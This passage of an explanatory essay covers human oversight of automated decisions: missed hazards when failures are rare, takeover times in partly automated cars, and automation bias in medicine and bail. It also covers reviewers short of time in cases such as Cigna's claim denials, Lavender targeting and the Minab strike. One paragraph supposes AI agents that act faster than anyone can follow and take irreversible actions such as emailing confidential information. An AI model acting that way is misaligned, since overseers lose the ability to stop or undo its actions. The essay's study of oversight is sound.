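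In the last row the evidence is clearer, perhaps because of a better display, and the overseer catches almost half the failures with only 12 false alarms. Telling people to be more careful can at best lower their threshold, but clearer evidence lets them catch more failures without many false alarms.

### Road hazards in a third of a second

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested whether drivers are more likely to miss a hazard when hazards are rare. They showed licensed drivers dashboard-camera clips, each a third of a second long, and asked whether the clip contained a hazard that needed an immediate response, such as a braking car or an animal in the road. The drivers learned after each answer whether they were right.

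The same participants missed 18.2% of hazards when half the clips contained one and 39.7% when only 4% did, while their false alarm rate fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. Their sensitivity hardly changed (*d′* was 2.31 when hazards were common and 2.53 when they were rare), so they had mostly raised their threshold for reporting a hazard. An ideal observer with the higher *d′* who treated misses and false alarms as equally bad would have missed about half the rare hazards, so the participants were somewhat more willing to report a hazard than that observer would have been.

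With another group, the researchers compared hazard rates of 10% and 1%. Participants missed 36.6% of the hazards at the higher rate and 56.9% at the lower one. The second figure is less precise because each person saw only five hazards among 500 clips. If that miss rate applied to a supervisor, they would catch at most about 43% of failures, even if they correctly judged and stopped every failure they noticed.

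The researchers warned half of this group that people tend to miss rare events and told them to watch for such events, but the warning made no significant difference. In another experiment, participants could change each answer before it counted, in case they were pressing "no hazard" out of habit. They still missed 34.1% of rare hazards, compared with 18% of common ones.

Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, combined these results with 48 other drivers' ratings of how dangerous the same clips were. Participants missed fewer of the most dangerous hazards overall, but they still missed them at least twice as often when hazards were rare. For these hazards, the chance to correct an answer did reduce the effect of rarity. This suggests that some of the misses were slips of the finger, though a driver who presses the wrong pedal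 may not have a chance to correct the mistake.

Rarity can also slow people down. In *Safety in numbers*, Beanland, Lenné and Underwood (2014) asked people in a driving simulator to report every bus and motorcycle, and people were slower to spot whichever was rare. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* (2026), participants responded to a hazard that came with a warning sound in an average of 0.28 seconds when every clip contained one, and 1.67 seconds when only half did. The two averages come from separate experiments, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

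### Looking away and looking back

Participants in these experiments were at least looking at the road. William Horrey and Christopher Wickens used a driving simulator to study what happens when drivers look away. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes their experiment in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). The participants drove manually while sometimes looking at a display inside the car. Occasionally a hazard appeared just after they looked back at the road, about 2.5 seconds before a collision.

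After looking away from the road for less than 1.1 seconds, drivers took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond and had no collisions. After looking away for more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and crashed more often. The hazard appeared only once their eyes were back on the road, so they could see it from the start, but it seems they also needed time to work out what was happening.

A National Academies analysis of crashes and near-crashes outside simulators found that a combination of three glance measures predicted them best. One was the share of time the driver's eyes were off the road between three seconds and one second before the crash, and another was the average length of glances away during the last 12 seconds.

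Partly automated cars make long glances away from the road easier, because the car stays in its lane while the driver reads a map. The NTSB report describes two drivers who hit stationary vehicles at night while supervising hands-free Fords. One had looked at the road for only about one of the last five seconds before the crash. The other had faced forward throughout but also failed to react, probably because of alcohol and a phone held in her line of sight. Gaze data can therefore rule out that a driver noticed a hazard, but can't confirm it.

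The NTSB also thought expectation mattered. In light traffic late at night, drivers don't expect a car to be stopped in their lane. From a distance, a stationary car can look much like a moving one, and the main clue that it's stationary is that its image grows as drivers approach. If they glance at it for only a fraction of a second, they may not notice this growth.

### How long taking over takes

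Sometimes the machine detects the problem itself and signals a person to take over, as a Level 3 car does. Gaube and colleagues treat this handover as a separate demand from detecting errors. The overseer has to understand the situation well enough to take control safely, but does not have to discover the problem first.

Researchers measure takeover time from the car's request, or from when the danger appears if there is no request, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants. The average was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels about 85 metres.

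The averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one experiment people braked for a bright red stop sign after an average of 0.87 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. Within individual studies, several conditions changed the average:

- Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds.
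- Having closed eyes beforehand added 1.19 seconds, compared with staying alert.
- A visual task that left the hands free, such as watching a film on a fixed screen, added 0.29 seconds.
- A sound or vibration cut 1.41 seconds, compared with a purely visual request.
- Having already taken over once in the experiment cut 1 second.

The figures for closed eyes and for the type of request come from five or fewer studies each.

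Three seconds' warning is probably not enough. Liang (2025) notes that drivers who have more time generally take longer to respond but take over better. A driver with ten seconds can check the mirrors first, whereas one with three may just grab the wheel. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite concluded that less than 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver, and another suggested that 10 seconds was probably adequate. The drivers whose Tesla Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact had almost no chance of avoiding the crash.

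Averages also hide the slowest people, who are the most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), who helped write the meta-analysis, make this point about it in *Transition from automated to manual driving*. They add that it measured how quickly people took over, not how well, and that participants knew they were in an experiment. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Someone whose car has driven without trouble for six months will probably be slower than someone in a simulator who is waiting for something to happen. Averages also leave out drivers who never react, because they have no takeover time.

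These figures are even less reassuring for Level 2 drivers, who may get no request at all.

### How far the laboratory results carry over

After 75 years of research, psychologists still disagree about what changes during a long watch. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that people raise their threshold for reporting a signal. In the same year Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that people become less sensitive to signals. For a while the speed of the task seemed to explain the difference, because sensitivity appeared to fall mainly when events came quickly. *The vigilance decrement* reports recent doubts about this explanation and discusses another possibility, that people stop paying attention for a while. Someone who daydreams for five minutes reports no signals and raises no false alarms, which in the data can look like a higher threshold combined with lower sensitivity.

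Why a person misses a failure affects what would help. If a driver has stopped looking, a clearer display won't help until something draws her eyes back to it. If she is looking but no longer expects a failure, a break may refresh her without changing that expectation.

More complicated tasks give conflicting results. The National Academies chapter describes experiments in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. In another experiment, people monitoring just three displays got worse almost immediately. Training may explain some of the difference, since people who had practised a detection task until it became automatic performed steadily. Driving is varied and most drivers are well practised, so the classic decline may be a poor guide to what happens on the road. But variety does not remove the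 effect of rarity, since the hazards in the dashboard clips were varied too.

Feedback is the strongest reason for caution about those clips. When Kosovicheva and colleagues stopped telling participants whether each answer was right, the effect of rarity nearly disappeared. Participants missed 26.6% of rare hazards and 23.6% of common ones, though Song and Wolfe found a small effect in the same data after accounting for the danger ratings. In other experiments without feedback, people have done the opposite and widened their definition of a target as it became rarer. When blue dots became less common, for example, they began calling some purplish dots blue.

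Real overseers differ in how much feedback they get. Drivers mostly learn that they did not need to brake, which Kosovicheva and colleagues think may make them less likely to respond to real hazards. A driver supervising a good Level 2 system learns the same thing each time she prepares to intervene and the car handles the situation without her. A caseworker who approves a wrong decision may never hear about it. The clip experiments therefore probably apply better to the driver than to the caseworker, though a real driver usually sees a hazard for longer than a third of a second and has much more to lose.

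Evidence from real jobs suggests that the problem also occurs outside laboratories. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity can't explain all of these misses, because some tumours and weapons are hard to see however often they appear. The same paper describes a laboratory test of seven remedies, including making searchers slow down and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and participants received feedback. People then found more of the rare targets, but they also raised more false alarms.

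## How well people judge a machine's recommendations

A doctor listens to a recording of a patient's heart while a program labels it "normal", and she has to judge whether the label is right. The program gives her an answer to check every time, whereas a driver on a quiet motorway has to stay alert for a failure that may never come. People doing the doctor's kind of task sometimes accept wrong answers and sometimes overturn correct ones.

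Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. For example, a doctor might see that the machine has labelled a recording "normal" and barely listen to it. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) describes two common results: people miss the system's errors, or they follow the system without considering information that contradicts it.

Anchoring is the influence of a first answer on later judgements. A doctor anchored on "normal" still listens to the patient's heart, but she may dismiss a faint murmur as background noise. Telling her to check more carefully may not help much, because she is already checking.

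AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* quotes an editorial by Rohan Khera of Yale and colleagues, who point out that automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, may benefit patients where a model performs well and harm them where it doesn't. People also reject good advice, and they tend to forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than another person's. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes clinicians who reject correct output but accept wrong output that fits what they already believed.

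Experience doesn't reliably protect people from accepting wrong advice. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites research in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice about mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases. Training may not protect them either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of physicians who could choose whether to consult a language model. Patel reports in the newsletter *AI-Rx* that 44 physicians took 20 hours of training, which included how to spot the model's errors, and that those who then received flawed suggestions were still swayed by them.

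### When review makes decisions more accurate

As in the benefits office, review makes decisions more accurate only if the reviewer corrects more of them than she spoils. If the machine is right with probability *a*, and she corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *w* of its correct decisions, the break-even rule is:

(1 − *a*)*c* > *aw*

The table applies it to a reviewer who corrects 40% of errors and spoils 3% of correct decisions.

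| Machine's accuracy | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Correct decisions spoiled per 1,000 cases | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 24 | 85.6% |
| 90% | 40 | 27 | 91.3% |
| 95% | 20 | 28.5 | 94.15% |
| 99% | 4 | 29.7 | 96.43% |

The reviewer is equally good in every row, but she improves the 80% machine's results and worsens the 95% machine's, because the better machine leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to spoil. She breaks even when the machine's accuracy is *c*/(*c* + *w*), or about 93%. To improve the results of a machine that is 99% accurate while still catching 40% of its errors, she would have to spoil fewer than about 0.4% of its correct decisions.

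A reviewer who overrides at random reverses correct and incorrect decisions at the same rate, so *c* equals *w*. She can only improve on the machine's decisions if it is wrong more than half the time.

In practice, *c* and *w* change with the machine. A better machine's remaining errors are probably harder to spot, and people who trust it more will override it less, which lowers both numbers. A hospital that measured its doctors' performance with an old program therefore can't assume the same figures will hold for a new one.

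The rule can also take account of how much harm each error does. If a corrected error would have done *k* times as much harm as a spoiled decision does, the condition becomes:

*k*(1 − *a*)*c* > *aw*

With the 95% machine, the reviewer corrects 20 errors and adds 28.5, so review is worthwhile if *k* is more than about 1.43. *k* could easily be that high if she mostly catches cancers the machine missed and the errors she adds mostly lead to unnecessary follow-up scans. But if she mostly overturns correct warnings of cancer, *k* is below 1 and review does even more harm than it would if all errors were equally bad. For the 99% machine, *k* would have to be more than about 7.4.

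All of this assumes that everyone agrees on what a correct decision is. Green and Chen (2021) warn in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that showing officials a risk score may lead them to give risk more weight at the expense of other values, which would change public policy without democratic debate. For example, a caseworker who sees a fraud score might correctly conclude that fraud is unlikely but never ask whether a child was in hospital.

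### Pretrial risk scores

Some early experiments on this question were about bail. For *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen recruited 554 people online in 2018. Each participant read a few sentences about each of 25 real defendants and estimated the chance that the defendant, if released, would miss court or be arrested again. Some also saw the estimate of a simple statistical model, which was about as accurate as the ones US courts use.

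Green and Chen scored each prediction as 1 minus the squared difference between it and the outcome, so a perfect prediction scores 1 and a prediction of 50% always scores 0.75.

| | Average score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People who saw the model's estimate | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The model alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

People predicted more accurately when they saw the model's estimate, but they would have done better still by copying it. Only 23.7% of those who saw the estimate outperformed the model. Participants were also poor judges of when to rely on themselves. The more confident they were in their predictions, the worse they tended to do, and their opinions of the model's accuracy were unrelated to how well it had done on their 25 cases.

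The model did not use race, but participants could see it. When the model's estimate was higher than people's unaided average, participants moved 68% of the way towards it for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants. They were also more likely to raise the model's estimate for Black defendants. Green and Chen traced these changes largely to details such as earlier arrests, which the model had already counted, so participants were in effect counting them twice.

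*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, published by Green and Chen later in 2019, reports a larger experiment comparing several ways of presenting the model's estimate. In it, 1,156 people predicted defendants' behaviour and 732 predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. Making a prediction before seeing the estimate worked best. In the bail task it raised the average score from 0.774 to 0.782, while the model scored 0.803. Learning the outcome after each case made people's predictions worse. They saw that each defendant either had or hadn't broken the terms of release, and started giving answers of 0% and 100%.

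These differences are small. About 32% of the defendants in the bail task broke the terms of their release, so someone who answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.78, as high as the best group of participants. The participants in these experiments were also not judges and had only a few lines of text about each defendant, so they had little chance to show what a person can add.

### What happens across many experiments

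We can compare the performance of a person working with a machine to that of the person alone, or to that of whichever of the two does better alone. A hospital that will never let software diagnose patients by itself may care only about the first comparison. But if the person is there to correct the machine's errors, the pair needs to do better than the machine alone.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in standard deviations so they could compare results from different tasks. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

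When people were better than the AI at the task, people and AI together outperformed either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is also how most human oversight works.

In one of the experiments, the same kind of participants used the same screen to identify fake hotel reviews and to classify photographs of birds. The AI was 73% accurate at both tasks.

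| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

To reach 90% on the birds, participants must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. On the hotel reviews, they must have changed at least 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Someone who can't tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for judging whether the AI has made a mistake.

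This pattern suggests that a reviewer who was once worth having may no longer be as the machine improves. Wilson and colleagues conclude that better models may lead to worse outcomes, but that doesn't follow from the averages. A better model can widen the gap between the pair and the machine alone while the pair's accuracy still improves, as it does in every row of the break-even table.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find and analyse new experiments on generative AI, which writes text or makes images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is less secure because only 171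 of the 1,955 results include the AI's performance alone. The researchers also checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Still, it is striking that the pattern held after such a large change in the technology.

### Physicians and a failing heart-sound program

Most of these experiments hold the AI's accuracy steady. In a hospital, though, a program may work well for months and then become less accurate, perhaps because of a software fault or a change in the mix of patients, and its overseers are supposed to notice.

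Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 30 practising physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with a program's help. The researchers told them the program had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, then lowered its accuracy every ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

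Half the participants saw the program's answer first. The other half had to classify the recording themselves before seeing the program's answer, and could then change their minds. Researchers call this second procedure cognitive forcing, and hope it will stop people from anchoring on the machine's answer.

While the program was 90% accurate, participants were right 81.5% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. They must have overturned at least 9.4% of its correct answers, and more if they corrected any of its errors.

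By the last ten recordings, all of the program's answers were wrong, so participants could be right only by overruling it, which they did 58.3% of the time. That was lower than their accuracy before they saw the program's answers. If they had also caught 58.3% of its errors at the start, they would have changed about 16% of its correct answers to wrong ones. At those rates, review stops helping once a program is more than about 78% accurate.

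Making a judgement first did not help overall. When the program was always wrong, participants who judged first gave the right final answer 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the program's answer first. Their initial answers stayed about as accurate throughout the experiment, so they were changing correct answers to wrong ones. Their confidence in those initial answers also fell sooner than their trust in the program. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the claim of 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the program.

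Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the program had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

This was a small experiment, and a doctor would normally be able to examine the patient. The program's accuracy always fell in the same order, and in the last stage the on-screen picture no longer matched the sound. The researchers added the mismatch as another clue that something was wrong, but it may have confused people instead. A real fault would probably be less obvious than a program that is always wrong, and a tired doctor with other patients waiting might do worse.

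The result seems to contradict Green and Chen, whose participants did best when they made a prediction first. But their model predicted better than the participants throughout, so moving towards its estimates was usually a good idea, and seeing them taught people to predict better. Forming a view first may help people learn from a good adviser without helping them resist a bad one. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which laypeople and physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own judgement, but in Schlicker's experiment, the people who saw the recommendation first overruled it more at the end.

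### Why an explanation can raise trust but not accuracy

An obvious response is to have the machine explain its answer. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) note that a language model can explain in plain words why a diagnosis seems likely, which can help physicians understand and verify the model's reasoning.

Explanations help when the reviewer can check them. If a program reports a murmur between the first and second heart sounds, a doctor can replay that part of the recording. An explanation that the overall pattern is typical of a healthy heart gives her nothing to test. It may still make the answer seem better supported, even though the program can produce the same explanation just as easily when the answer is wrong.

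An explanation that makes people more willing to accept every answer, without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, lowers both *c* and *w*. Suppose the reviewer in the break-even table now corrects 30% of errors instead of 40%, and spoils 2% of correct decisions instead of 3%. Accuracy after review falls from 85.6% to 84.4% with the 80% machine, but rises from 94.15% to 94.6% with the 95% machine, because she had been overriding that machine too often.

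In a later experiment, Green and Chen told some participants which facts had raised or lowered the model's estimate, but this didn't improve their predictions. Across the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the study that Columbia DBMI describes, physicians deferred most strongly when they saw a language model's explanation before forming their own view.

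The newer analysis is more encouraging. Vaccaro and colleagues found that generative AI improved people's performance more when it gave an explanation. People may now be able to use explanations to check answers, or explanations may make them defer more, which improves their results when the AI is better than they are. The analysis compares different experiments, so it can't show which is true.

### The judges who did better than the algorithm

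If most reviewers make a good machine's decisions worse, it matters which ones don't. The best evidence comes from real bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A judge's preference for releasing more people therefore doesn't affect the result, and she does better than the algorithm only if she is better at predicting who will miss court or be arrested again. To account for defendants who were never released, the paper used differences in strictness between judges, as the New York bail study did.

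On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

These more successful judges were hard to pick out in advance. They had about as many years of experience as their colleagues, and overruled the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to be how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The more successful judges were also more likely to order treatment or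 counselling.

The less successful judges reacted more to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more unrelated low-risk defendants, and their predictions didn't improve.

This partly supports the argument that people can see what is missing from the record. A few of the judges could, but to benefit from the extra information they had to know which parts of it to ignore. Angelova and colleagues think that training the other judges to concentrate on the most relevant factors might help, though their evidence about what the judges were thinking is only suggestive.

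The bird photographs are a different kind of success, because ordinary participants were better at that task than the AI. Another possibility is to give the person and the machine different jobs. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Only three experiments in the earlier analysis had planned such a division. The benefits office could divide the work this way by leaving the wage records to software and the reasons for a late declaration to a caseworker.

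### What reliance does to professional skill

A reviewer's skill can also decline over the years. Bainbridge worried that operators would lose abilities they no longer used, and the same may happen to doctors who rely on AI.

Colonoscopy provides the best-known example. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for growths called polyps, some of which can turn into cancer. AI can highlight possible polyps on the screen, and Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* cites an analysis of 43 clinical trials in which doctors found more polyps with its help. But in 2025, researchers who studied four Polish clinics reported that doctors had become worse at finding precancerous growths without AI. In these unassisted examinations, they found at least one in about 28% of patients before the clinics introduced the technology and about 22% afterwards.

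The drop is large, but the study compared two periods and did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so differences in the patients or in how busy the doctors were may have contributed. The study also can't show whether the doctors had lost the ability to recognise a growth or had become less attentive when they knew the AI was off. Patients could still be better off overall if most examinations use AI and the AI works.

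There is little other evidence on whether people keep their skills when they use a machine's recommendations, and the pooled experiments on generative AI provide none. In the heart-sound experiment, participants' unaided accuracy held up over 40 recordings, but one session is too short to show a loss of skill. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making an independent judgement first might help doctors stay in practice, even though it did not help them catch the program's errors. In Green and Chen's experiment, participants who saw the model's estimates after each prediction made better initial predictions than people who never saw them. However, these participants were beginners, who can learn from a machine even when an expert would do better to practise without it.

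A loss of skill matters for oversight even if the machine rarely needs correcting. The reviewer who corrects 40% of errors and spoils 3% of correct decisions raises the accuracy of a 90% accurate machine to 91.3%. If years of relying on the machine reduce the share of errors she corrects to 25%, and nothing else changes, accuracy after her review falls to 89.8%, slightly below the machine's accuracy without her.

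## When reviewers lack the time or the authority to say no

A reviewer can recognise a wrong decision and still be unable to stop it, for example because she has only a few seconds for each case.

### Seconds per case

Suppose an office makes 10,000 automated decisions a day and employs five people to review them, each working eight hours. Together they have 40 hours, which leaves 14.4 seconds for each case, even if they take no breaks and files load instantly. If a careful review takes six minutes, the office needs 1,000 hours of work a day, or 125 reviewers.

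The five reviewers could insist on taking six minutes per case, but they would then finish only 400 of the 10,000 cases that arrive each day. If they are in the loop, meaning each decision needs their approval, the backlog grows by 9,600 cases every day, and someone will soon tell them to work faster. If they are on the loop, meaning decisions take effect unless a reviewer objects, the other 9,600 go through unseen. Reviewers who check a random 4% of cases can't catch more than about 4% of the errors, however good they are.

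Reviewers who can't check every decision can catch more errors if the cases they see are chosen well. Suppose 5% of 10,000 daily decisions are wrong, which makes 500 errors, and a program picks out 400 doubtful cases that contain 100 of them. Errors would make up a quarter of the cases reviewed, so reviewers would be less likely to miss them than if errors were rare. But reviewers could catch at most 20% of all errors, because the other 400 would go through unreviewed.

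Saying no also tends to take longer than saying yes. Approving a decision may take one click, while overturning it may require a written reason and a phone call. Suppose an override takes ten minutes. Each of the five reviewers is responsible for 2,000 cases a day, 100 of them wrong. Correcting all 100 would take 1,000 minutes, but a reviewer's working day has only 480. Even if she recognised every error instantly and spent no time on approvals, she could correct only 48. A manager who saw that she overrode 2.4% of decisions might conclude that the software was nearly always right.

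### Permission to disagree

Productivity targets make this worse. At 14.4 seconds a case, a ten-minute override takes as long as reviewing about 42 cases, so a reviewer whose manager counts finished cases falls behind each time she overrides the software.

She may also worry about being blamed. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, she should override whenever she thinks the machine is more likely wrong than right. But she may expect a penalty of *B*ₒ for an override that turns out to be wrong and *B*ₐ for approving a decision that turns out to be wrong. If she wants to protect herself, she will override only when her estimate *q* of the chance that the machine is wrong satisfies:

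*q* > *B*ₒ/(*B*ₒ + *B*ₐ)

If a wrong override would harm a reviewer four times as much as a wrong approval, overriding is in her interest only when she is more than 80% sure the software is wrong. Such an imbalance is plausible because she alone is responsible for the override, while many people share responsibility for the software. The imbalance can also reverse after a scandal about wrong approvals, when reviewers may start rejecting good decisions to be safe.

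Even a reviewer with full authority to stop a system may have no effective way to do it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks, which restore an earlier state, might not work for AI agents. An agent may act faster than anyone can follow or interact with other agents, and some of its actions, such as emailing confidential information, can't be undone. The paper also notes that oversight adds costs and reduces the autonomy that makes agents useful. Whoever pays for the agent therefore has a reason to keep oversight light.

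### Insurance claims at 1.2 seconds each

In many US states, a doctor employed by a health insurer must review a claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, reviewed claims. Cigna kept a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis, and a program called PXDX flagged claims that didn't match. Doctors then signed the refusals in batches, without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

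Company documents showed that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Spending six minutes on each claim would have taken 30,000 hours instead of about 100. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. If she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many of these cases they had handled.

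The reviews were fast because that saved Cigna money. Before PXDX, a nurse and then a doctor would look at a doubtful claim, and refusing it could cost a few hundred dollars in staff time, so it made more sense to pay for a cheap test. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and estimated that it would refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 a claim, less than the cost of a conventional review, so the saving depended on the doctors not reading the files.

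Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody lost any care. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and declined to answer further questions. The evidence that they did so is strong. The counts and times come from Cigna's own records, and Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created PXDX, said on the record that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

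The documents don't show how many of the refusals were wrong. If the list was medically sound, a refusal could be correct even after a 1.2-second review, but the decision would have come entirely from the list. A doctor who had not seen the patient's records could have declined to sign, but had no way of knowing which refusals to object to, so the oversight was nominal even if every refusal was correct.

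Muney and other former executives pointed out that patients could appeal. Cigna expected about 5% of them to do so. At that rate, nobody would look again at 285,000 of 300,000 refusals. Appealing could also be hard work. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and on appeal a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

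Maryland's insurance regulator told the reporters that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law. Later in 2023, two Cigna members sued the company in federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, they accuse it of failing to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that the state requires. In 2025, a judge allowed part of the case to go ahead.

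### The twenty-second checks reported in Gaza

In April 2024 two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's military had used an AI system called Lavender to identify people in Gaza as targets for assassination. Fortune (2024) noted that the military had previously allowed such killings only after a thorough assessment found that the person was a senior Hamas operative.

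The report relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said they had taken part, according to The Washington Times (2024). It claimed that early in the war officers did not have to check why Lavender had picked someone or look at the intelligence behind the choice. One officer described the human role as often a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target. Nover, in *Israel's lethal AI*, cites press reports that Lavender marked 37,000 people as potential targets and had a known error rate of 10%.

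At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, so one officer could finish in 26 eight-hour days. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of those people did not belong on it.

Israel's military did not deny that Lavender existed. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) records that the military rejected "outright" the claim that its AI tools were part of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people. In a reply quoted in The Conversation, the military said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law.

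The military's reply and the officers' account don't necessarily contradict each other, because the military could require analysts to verify every target while some officers spend only 20 seconds doing it. The existence of the system is well supported, but the 20-second figure comes from one anonymous person describing their own habit, and the typical time could have been longer or shorter. Logs of when each officer opened and approved a target would show how long the reviews took.

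The Conversation also mentions a 2023 report in which an Israeli intelligence source said it was "not feasible at all" for a person to review every AI-generated target. If that is true, ordering people to review every target more carefully would have failed for lack of time, just as five people can't spend six minutes on each of 10,000 cases.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, though other counts are higher.

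Just Security reports that a preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible and that old intelligence had led to the error. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and US records still listed it as a military target. Satellite images showed that a fence had separated it from the base years before and that it had a playground and brightly painted walls. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. The US government has not accepted responsibility.

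AI was certainly part of the wider campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven, built by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources. According to The Decoder, it included Anthropic's Claude model and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

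Maven's part in this strike is less certain. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the most detailed account, a Bloomberg investigation. Bloomberg spoke to officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who said that the site went into Maven with its outdated label and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some staff had apparently expected Maven to flag old or contradictory records, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that nothing shows its software was at fault.

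Other accounts blame people. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) relies on former military officials and others familiar with the campaign. An article in Lawfare argues that AI's involvement is not the real problem. These accounts can be reconciled with Bloomberg's, because expecting software to make a check it doesn't make is a human mistake and a form of automation bias. Nobody has reported that Maven ordered or launched the attack. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a person made the final decision, though he was giving his own assessment.

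If the officials are right, the people who could have stopped the strike were short of time and information. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%. The team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, went from ten people to one, who would have needed 125 working days to check 1,000 targets at an hour each. No specialist from any of the civilian harm teams reviewed the school.

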